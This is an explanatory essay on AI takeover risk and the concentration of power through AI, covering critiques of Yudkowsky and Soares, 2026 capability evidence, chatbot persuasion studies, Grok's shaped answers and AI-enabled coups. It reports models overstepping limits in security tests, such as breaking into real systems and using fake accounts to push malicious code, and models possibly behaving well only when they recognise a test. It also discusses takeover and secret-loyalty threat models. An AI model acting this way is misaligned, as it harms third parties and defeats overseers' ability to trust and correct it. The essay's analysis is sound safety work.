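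In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis from the day its training ends, and it goes on to take over the world. The hypothesis was arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics when Kraus reviewed the book, but a proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. AI has therefore reached Sable's level in mathematics without taking over the world. The story's timing now seems less far-fetched, but its other steps require abilities that a proof does not demonstrate.

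AI also does a growing share of the research at the laboratories and writes most of their code. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

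Some forecasters still brought their dates forward because of the estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, some company will probably have AI in 2027 that it would give up all its human researchers to keep. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster among them who expected this soonest had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

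Automated research need not lead to superintelligence, though. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the expected feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and that research produces better AI. The second stage could fail if laboratories have plenty of automated researchers but too few chips to run their experiments. Davidson thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest version of this objection, but chip shortages could still slow progress later.

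Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so laboratories can train models on huge numbers of problems. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

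Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call this difference a "growing chasm" in their November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital, for instance, has to change its procedures, training and liability rules before a better diagnostic system helps many patients. They therefore want institutional reform and more investment in society's resilience.

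Their argument is strong for jobs and public services. It has less force against Yudkowsky and Soares, who imagine a system that acts on its own, without needing institutions such as hospitals to adopt it. But such a system would still need money, machines and laboratories, and would get these sooner if people had already connected AI to everything.

### Can training fix an AI's goals?

Engineers build a language model by running an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the model gives good answers. They do not write its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read the numbers to find out what the model will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

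They use "want" to describe only how a system behaves. A chess program wants to win in the sense that it protects its queen, sets traps and adapts to its opponent's moves. They argue that rewarding success in training produces systems that want things in this sense, but not necessarily the things their trainers intended. Similarly, evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and people ended up craving ice cream. It is also hard to say what we want in the first place. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate this with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and then could not eat.

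Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer to stop it, test the results and make changes, whereas AI companies do all three and must satisfy customers and laws. Collier adds in *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, that today's models learn from human writing and that their motives are rarely alien when they go wrong. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users does so because flattery keeps them coming back. She also points out that Yudkowsky held the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design an AI's mind by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself.

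A conclusion can still hold after one of its supporting arguments fails, but Collier is right that readers should ask which argument it now mainly depends on. If it is the argument that an AI's values change as it improves itself, the opacity of today's models matters much less. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones, a point Collier accepts.

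In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

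Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Because of a configuration error, the models had internet access even though their instructions said they did not. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other case as severe. This is only partly reassuring, because the first scan flagged just 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and a model without access could not have done this kind of damage.

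In these incidents, the models overstepped while pursuing a task that people had given them. This is good evidence that training had not taught them to respect limits reliably, but not evidence of a hidden goal hostile to humanity. Newer models behaved better in the British test, but Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized the test. If recognizing the test was the reason, the good results are weak evidence of how the models behave when they believe the stakes are real.

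### Would it seek power, and could it win?

Step 3 rests on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some things help with almost any goal, including staying in operation, acquiring resources, becoming more intelligent and preventing anyone from changing the goal. A system whose only goal is to finish a calculation therefore has some reason to resist being switched off.

One objection is that nobody will build AI with ambitions of its own. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks market demand will lead somebody to build it, because assistants, trading systems and military robots are all more useful when they act independently. But a system has a reason to stop if its goal is small or if it gives enough weight to obeying people, and the general argument leaves this out. Whether training can supply that reason is the problem raised in step 2.

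In a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also object that AI depends on people to mine metals, build power stations and make chips, so a superintelligence would protect us for the same reason that we protect plants that produce oxygen. This dependence would give it a motive to keep people alive but not to leave them in charge, and the dependence would end if machines took over the work.

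Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, thinks the argument fails at step 4. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a fight between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The superintelligence might think thousands of times faster than we do and copy itself in minutes. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, Lee answers that intelligence is not power. Alan Turing and Enrico Fermi helped win the Second World War, but Churchill and Roosevelt stayed in control because they commanded the factories and armies that made the scientists' ideas useful.

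Lee also finds a tension between the book's early chapters, which say that a trained AI is too complex for anyone to predict, and its suggestion that a superintelligence might need less than a week to master DNA well enough to design new life forms. Living things are complex too, and biologists learn what works through slow experiments that often fail. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would extract more from existing data, rely on simulation and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. These methods would save time, but they cannot show that the savings would be enough.

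Lee's best argument is an analogy with chess. A person can avoid losing to a chess program by running a second copy and playing the moves it recommends. Similarly, people facing a rogue superintelligence could take advice from its nearest rival, which another company would probably release within months. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that nobody would know how to keep the rival on our side either, and that the AI systems might cooperate against us.

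Lee's defence depends on two conditions that the earlier steps make doubtful. First, the gap between the best system and the next must be small. If AI doubles the speed of research, a three-month lead becomes worth six months of progress at the old pace. Second, the rival system must be loyal. Companies train their models by similar methods, so a flaw that made one system treacherous could well be present in the others. But Kraus points out that the defenders would not need perfect loyalty, because a few trustworthy systems might be enough to expose a conspiracy.

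### Would losing control mean that everyone dies?

A system could take power from humanity and leave people alive. Collier reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence could dominate the world but disagree more about whether this would lead to extinction. Carlsmith multiplies probabilities to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe, which would not necessarily involve extinction.

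Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill people without malice. In their fictional scenario, an AI called Sable releases a pandemic as it takes over, and later covers the planet with power plants and solar panels. They consider whether an AI might spare us because it wants to trade with us, finds us useful or likes keeping pets, and answer that a system with alien purposes would always find a better use for the same resources. They say such a system wouldn't happen to create a flourishing human future, just as we don't happen to build houses with a prime number of stones.

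This answer works if the system cares nothing about people. Training on human writing might leave it with a slight concern for us, and a system that commanded the resources of the solar system would need very little of them to keep eight billion people alive. But slight concern would not guarantee us good lives, since the system could keep us alive the way people keep livestock.

ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that an extinction event must reach virtually everyone, everywhere, which rules out most ordinary weapons as a cause. This is a weaker reason to doubt that a system already in control could cause extinction, because such a system would have no deadline and could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

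Nielsen thinks the debate about rogue machines has distracted people from a simpler route to extinction. There may be a cheap technology that could kill nearly everyone, and superintelligence would make it easier to discover and use. He mentions mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones, which immune systems might fail to recognise. If such a technology exists, even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous, because someone it obeyed might want to use that technology.

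### Would people see it coming?

Richards and his co-authors think extinction is possible, but their main claim is that people would have many chances to stop first. Mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories would all have to run without human workers before an AI could do without us, and each stage of that automation would be one of those chances.

Swoboda and colleagues divide these checkpoints into those before and those after a superintelligence exists. They put little trust in the later ones, because the system could copy itself to many places, steal what it needed by hacking, or make itself so essential to power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos. The earlier ones are more promising, but they work only if people recognise the danger and agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the Future of Life Institute's six-month pause.

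In the Sable story, intelligence agencies blame the AI's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects AI when a plague breaks out. Kraus finds this implausible, and events in 2026 support his view. After the Mythos 5 incident, the AI Security Institute stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests. In September, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI", where METR's president testified (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

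Agreeing that a limit has been reached is harder than noticing a problem. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for the automation of its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. If a company and its reviewer can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, even after the fact, competing governments will find it harder to agree in time.

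Yudkowsky and Soares's deeper objection is that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Engineers can safely study an AI that is too weak to kill them, but they learn from it only how weak AI behaves. Kraus and Collier answer that this assumes a sudden jump in ability. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, the lessons should mostly carry over. Collier complains that the book gives this crucial assumption two sentences, while Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on the assumption.

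He is partly right. Even with gradual progress, some system would be the first able to take over, and if it preferred to do so, it would have good reason to behave until then. But gradual progress would probably also produce earlier systems that tried too soon and failed. Those failures would be the most useful warnings people could get, so the argument for near-certain extinction depends on either a sudden jump in capability or people ignoring the warnings.

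### Why METR calls the present risk low

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low. Their best guess was that this was mainly because the models lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

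The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it removed nothing.

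A judgement that a model is safe because its abilities are limited holds only while they stay limited, and testers are finding the limits harder to locate. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concedes, among other limitations, that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that abilities may change suddenly with scale.

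### What no experiment has measured

Researchers can study current AI systems by counting proofs, timing tasks and reading transcripts of misbehaviour, but they have no record of a superintelligence, of a machine taking over a country, or of any technology that killed every human being. Nielsen compares the subject to climate science early in the twentieth century, when two leading scientists, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström, trusted different simple models and so disagreed about whether carbon dioxide could warm the planet. Better models and decades of measurement settled that dispute, but researchers cannot wait for measurements of extinction to settle this one.

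If the evidence from 2026 made the first two conditions in Carlsmith's table certain, so that people can build such AI and will, the remaining four would multiply to 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10 per cent, twice his original answer. The break-ins and the fake accounts give some reason to raise his figures for the third and fourth conditions, but no experiment has tested the fifth, that people would fail to stop a system that was trying to take over. How soon such AI arrives might still affect that condition. Carlsmith's estimates allowed for arrival as late as 2070, and someone who now expects it in 2027 should assume that researchers and governments will have much less time to prepare.

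## What changes if the same few people control both information and advanced AI?

If developers solve misalignment, a superintelligence will do what its owners tell it. That would remove one route to extinction, but it would give those owners more power than any press baron has had. Several AI companies already control major channels of information. SpaceX owns both X and the chatbot Grok, and Google and Meta run huge platforms alongside their AI laboratories.

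Concentrated control of information and the loss of control to superintelligence could be stages of one process, though people who fear one or the other usually treat them as competing dangers. Someone who controls both information and advanced AI could use the AI to influence what the public believes. A misled public might then let him use AI to replace the workers, officials and soldiers who could have stopped him.

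### How persuasive is a chatbot?

Unlike a newspaper article, a chatbot can answer each reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Those who talked to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved 11.8 points further than a control group.

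The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, but they also made more mistakes. Under those instructions, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the user, which many people fear most, increased persuasion by less than a percentage point.

A rich company has an advantage in making AI persuasive, but not a monopoly. A model's training affected its persuasiveness more than its size did, and the leading laboratories do that training in private. However, the researchers made a small open model at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o by using a second model to pick the most promising of at least twelve draft replies.

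Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Chatbots may influence voting intentions*, 2025). Science in Poland reports that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. This is roughly four times the effect of campaign advertising in 2016 and 2020.

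About 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles took part in similar experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, and Smithsonian Magazine reports an average shift of ten points in those countries. In all three countries, the bots that supported right-wing candidates made more false claims, despite instructions to stick to facts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a £1,000 prize. They moved participants' views by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. Most of the debaters then practised against the AI and still lost. They matched it only when the researchers slowed it to human typing speed and cut its replies from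 almost 300 words to about 50. The AI therefore seems to win mainly by making more factual claims than a person has time to type. Participants were also poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

An owner may care less about people's opinions than about what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a short conversation with an AI made British adults 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Instructions that made the AI better at changing minds did not make it better at getting signatures, so an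 owner who wanted to organize a protest would need a different bot from one who wanted to persuade the undecided.

All of these results come from people who had agreed to take part in a study, and few people seek out such conversations. A Pew survey cited in a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*) found that 8 per cent of Americans say they use chatbots for election information. If each of these users had one persuasive conversation and kept a 1.9-point shift, the average attitude among Americans would move by about 0.15 points.

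That could matter only in a very close election, but an owner would have many chances to repeat the message. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that about half of American adults now use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. The owner would not need to make the chatbot campaign, either. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted people's opinions, though nobody had asked the chatbot to persuade them.

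### Has an owner shaped the answers?

Grok is the best-documented case. In February 2025, users discovered instructions for Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instructions and blamed an employee who had acted without approval. Musk himself intervened a few months later, after Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that he promised to fix this by morning. The answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his own causes.

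The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper tested how much such changes matter by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before each conversation. A July 2025 prompt told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025).

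By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (FlowingData, 2025). A few sentences could therefore change the whole service's slant overnight, though not always in the direction the owner wanted.

Americans still saw Grok as left-wing at that point. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 people rated 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models. One of the researchers writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that people rated Grok the furthest left. These ratings support Musk's complaint that chatbots lean left. By March 2026, he and xAI were promoting Grok as the only "non-woke" one, according to Miller (2026), *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok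 update as only 'non-woke' platform*.

Grok differed from its competitors in more recent tests. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on issues in Sweden's 2026 election. Five models usually stayed near the centre, while Grok clearly departed from it on migration, crime and gender.

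*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk and then asked for an opinion. GPT agreed with users of every political identity about abortion. Grok 4.3 moved towards conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers, whereas the older Grok 3 had accommodated liberals as well. Because these conversations are normally private, it takes an experiment like this to notice that a chatbot treats people differently, whereas a rival newspaper can read a slanted editorial and reply to it.

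A model's political slant does not prove that its owner asked for it. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo made two models choose a candidate in nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92 per cent of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97 per cent. Nobody has shown that OpenAI ordered that result. Both companies' consumer apps refused to choose until the researchers worked around the refusal. The sources a model finds online may explain much of the difference between the two. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access.

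Grokipedia, the encyclopaedia that xAI's model writes, is another case where the owner's intention is hard to establish. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) used a text classifier to compare Grokipedia's biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's. The classifier rated Grokipedia's version as more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89 per cent of Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats.

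If Musk were rewarding his allies, the shift should be larger for Republicans in races where his political committee had spent money. The shift was 0.172 for those Republicans and 0.156 for Republicans in similar races, a difference well within the margin of error. Koch and Posztos think the model may write about each politician the way that politician's supporters would. Their classifier also does not always distinguish taking a side from describing one.

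An AI system may also defer to its owner's views without being told to, much as an editor guesses what a proprietor would like. Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison suspects that the model inferred this step from information about who owned it, according to Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*.

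Governments have started to pressure AI companies over what their chatbots say, as they do broadcasters. The New Republic reports that a 2025 order by Trump bars federal agencies from buying AI that fails his administration's test of "ideological neutrality". That July, Missouri's attorney general sent formal demands to four companies whose chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A company that wants government contracts has the same reason to please officials as a television owner who fears they will block a merger.

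An owner who is open about his aims may make his AI less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's mistakes about economics when they believed it was politically biased. Musk's boasts have probably made some users wary, so a quieter owner could do more harm.

### What if a ruler no longer needed people?

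On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The police and soldiers sent to stop them did not shoot, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. East Germany's rulers controlled the press and television, but they also needed thousands of armed men to obey them.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the British careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could end leaders' dependence on large numbers of willing workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone who runs something that large has to persuade people that the work is at least acceptable. A small group with millions of AI workers would not have to do this, and it could keep the best AI systems for itself.

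*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help people seize power. A head of state might insist on military AI that obeys him personally instead of the law. A developer might build in a secret loyalty, so that a system appears to serve everyone but helps one person when it matters. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is very good at strategy, hacking or weapons design. 80,000 Hours adds that a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to later systems it helps to build.

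An army would have to hand over a great deal to AI systems before any of this could work, and generals have strong reasons to test those systems first. But rivalry with another country might rush them. Coup plotters also might not need the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes taken a country while the rest stood aside.

80,000 Hours also describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI company executives could seize power openly by 2035 but have no reason to. In 2029 a company called Apex automates AI research. The American government, afraid of China, puts all AI development under a council. Apex holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's models predict that doing so would cause economic collapse. Citizens ask their own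 AI advisers, which run on one of the two companies' models, and are told that the merger is good for the country.

The Apex scenario shows how control of information and control of AI could work together. Fox viewers could change channels, but in the scenario the president, the journalists and the voters all consult systems built by the same people. The scenario requires Apex to stay far enough ahead that nobody else's AI can detect the bias in its systems. If a competitor or a foreign university had a model nearly as good, a president who suspected bias could use it to get a second forecast.

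### Can people lose control without a seizure of power?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody plotted to take it. They say economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot run without them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a song or an idea spreads only if people like it enough to pass it on. If AI can do all this more cheaply, each company or ministry has a sensible reason to switch, and people's wishes count for a little less each time one does.

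Losses in one area then speed up losses in another. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to spend on schools and more reason to pass the laws those companies want. The companies can pay for AI-made media that present the laws as inevitable, and voters who depend on state payments are in a poor position to object. The oil states Matthew Butterick describes lost some of their accountability in a similar way.

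People could lose their influence even if no AI were misaligned. Every system could do what its user asked while competition forced users to delegate more and more. A manager who insisted on reading each contract would lose business to one who let AI sign them. Eventually even the owners might be unable to change course without being ruined. In an oligarchy, by contrast, at least a few people still decide. Kulveit and his co-authors consider this loss of influence an existential risk because it could become permanent.

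One objection is that people could own the machines and live well on the income, as shareholders do, with AI advisers to warn them about this process. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that property rights and votes would remain effective once people had nothing else to bargain with. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they do little paid work yet have great influence in most democracies. But other people in those countries still do the work and staff the army, so the example cannot show what would happen if no people did.

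### Which checks would disappear?

Ordinary media capture mainly weakens one check on a ruler, the public's ability to find out what he has done. Advanced AI could weaken several others.

| Check on a ruler | When it worked | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and officials refuse orders | Leipzig, 1989 | Machines do the policing and the paperwork |
| The economy needs people's work | Polish strikers won the right to a free trade union in 1980 | A strike costs the ruler little |
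| One outlet publishes what the others hide | Channel N in Peru, 2000 | The AI advisers that most people consult play the story down |
| Foreign powers intervene | The defeat of Nazi Germany | One country's AI makes it stronger than all the others |
| The ruler dies | Spain after Franco's death in 1975 | AI continues to carry out his instructions |

Viktor Orbán lost office despite the media he controlled, and the rulers in Guriev and Treisman's theory manipulate the news because the public could overthrow them. If machines could put down any uprising, a ruler would no longer have to care what the public thought. Control of information would therefore matter most before then, while people could still refuse to hand over the army, the tax system and the civil service.

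If all five checks failed, lock-in could follow. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would be ineffective, that a government run by AI could preserve a leader's values after the leader died, and that a single world power would have no external enemies. Control of the media alone cannot produce lock-in, and no past dictatorship has achieved it.

But the checks may not all fail together. The fourth row of the table requires an enormous lead over every other country, including those with nuclear weapons. If two countries had similar AI, each would remain a threat to the other's ruler. People who seize power together also tend to quarrel, and each might have his own AI. 80,000 Hours accepts that power could stay dispersed, for instance if automated research speeds up progress less than expected or existing laws prove strong enough.

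The risk of misalignment deters people from using AI to seize power, because they would have to trust it with their lives. Better alignment would therefore make extinction less likely but a human takeover easier. A forecaster who becomes more optimistic about alignment should shift some of the probability they had assigned to extinction toward rule by a few people, rather than shifting all of it toward safe outcomes.

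### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and that life still does. Developers reward AI for seeming kind and honest, and they can watch its behaviour and even its reasoning far more closely than any parent can watch a child's. He therefore expects the average future AI to meet human moral standards better than the average person does.

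Comparing averages is a mistake, though, because only an unusual person or AI would take over the world. Davidson points out that we are more uncertain about AI's values than about people's, so the worst systems could be very bad. As an invented example, suppose values could be scored from bad to good, the scores followed a bell curve, and any person or AI scoring below 40 would seize power.

| | AI systems | People |
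|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 10 |
| Share who score below 40 | 7% | 16% |
| Average score of those below 40 | 31 | 35 |

In this example, AI is better than people on average and less likely to take over, but an AI that took over would be slightly worse than a person who did.

Davidson then questions the cut-off. He thinks whether someone seizes power depends more on respect for law and cooperation than on long-term goals. An AI could lack that respect and still want good things for people. A person who seizes power is likely to be unusually self-obsessed, and may be vengeful or sadistic, traits that training is unlikely to produce in an AI. He also expects a superintelligence to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though the ruler could take its advice. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human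 one.

Davidson's argument depends heavily on the assumption that an AI that behaves well in training has good values. An AI that only appeared kind would earn the same reward. The Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 had also behaved well in most ordinary use. Davidson acknowledges that future systems will spend much more of their training on automated tasks, such as programming, that reward finishing the job. A system that cared mainly about finishing jobs might do nothing of value with the world once it had control.

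Another reason to doubt Davidson's conclusion is that people may be more likely to survive under a dictator than under a misaligned AI. Even the worst dictators have left most of their subjects alive, because they needed them or wanted someone to rule. Automation would remove the need for subjects, but dictators would probably still want someone to rule. A misaligned AI might have neither reason to keep people alive, so anyone who cares above all about preventing extinction should fear it more. Davidson's view is more persuasive as a claim about the quality of life in the long run, since a cruel human regime could produce lives worse than death. He compares only how bad the two outcomes would be, not how likely they are.

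### Should a few developers hold advanced AI, or many?

People who fear misalignment or misuse often want to confine the most capable AI to a few trusted developers. A developer with no competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety, and fewer people could ask a powerful model to help design a pathogen. The persuasion experiments add another reason to restrict access, since anybody with modest resources can retrain an openly released model and bypass the large companies' safeguards, and nobody can recall the model once thousands of people have copied it.

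The opposing case is that the "trusted developers" would be the people best placed to take over. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose Western governments merging their AI projects, because a merger would concentrate power a great deal and might not slow the race with China. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policies to stop AI from spreading are hard to enforce and create single points of failure. They would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse.

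Competition would also make it harder for any one owner to control what people hear. Users who distrusted Grok could ask Claude, and a small charity could afford advocacy that once required a professional campaign. But releasing models widely would not give everyone the chips and electricity to run millions of copies, so the largest companies might still keep most of their advantage.

Whether wide access to AI is safer than tight control depends partly on whether defence can keep up with attack. A false news story does limited damage if thousands of people can use AI to expose it, but an engineered virus could kill millions before anyone produced a vaccine. This favours wide access to systems used for arguing, translating and checking facts, and tight control of those that could help people make weapons, though a single general-purpose model may do all of these things.

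Some measures should reduce both dangers. 80,000 Hours recommends auditing models for hidden goals, because an audit might catch a loyalty that an executive inserted as well as an aim that arose by accident. Better laboratory security would make it harder for outsiders to steal models and for insiders to tamper with them. Developers could train AI to obey the law even when its owner tells it not to, and legal protection for whistleblowers would help employees report an owner who tried to bypass this training. When a model is too dangerous to release, 80,000 Hours suggests giving access to several independent bodies, such as a legislature and outside auditors, so that the developer is not the only one able to use it.

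Companies could publish their chatbots' system prompts. xAI began doing so in 2025, but Begeek reports that the Convovo researchers found additional, hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests. So outside experiments like Timoneda's are also necessary, and researchers would have to repeat them with every new version.

Who appoints the auditors matters. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves. Auditors who answered to a legislature that includes opposition members would be harder for either a company or a president to control.

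These measures do not determine how many developers there should be, and allowing too many or too few may be hard to undo. A government cannot withdraw a model that is already in circulation. It can release a confined model later, but only as long as it remains stronger than the company it has given the monopoly to.

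## How do experts rank the two risks?

No survey of experts has ranked media owners against superintelligence. The closest study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), in which 272 specialists from 37 countries assessed 24 dangers from AI. They thought AI was about as likely to cause a catastrophe by concentrating power as by pursuing goals of its own, and somewhat less likely to cause one by spreading false information. Other surveys produce different rankings, mainly because they use a different deadline, count different harms or sample different people.

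### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no further precautions against AI, and once assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

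| Risk from AI | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Power centralization" is the study's term for the concentration of power through AI, and includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers release unsafe systems. The mitigated figure for false information comes from *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, published by the trade news site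 PPC Land.

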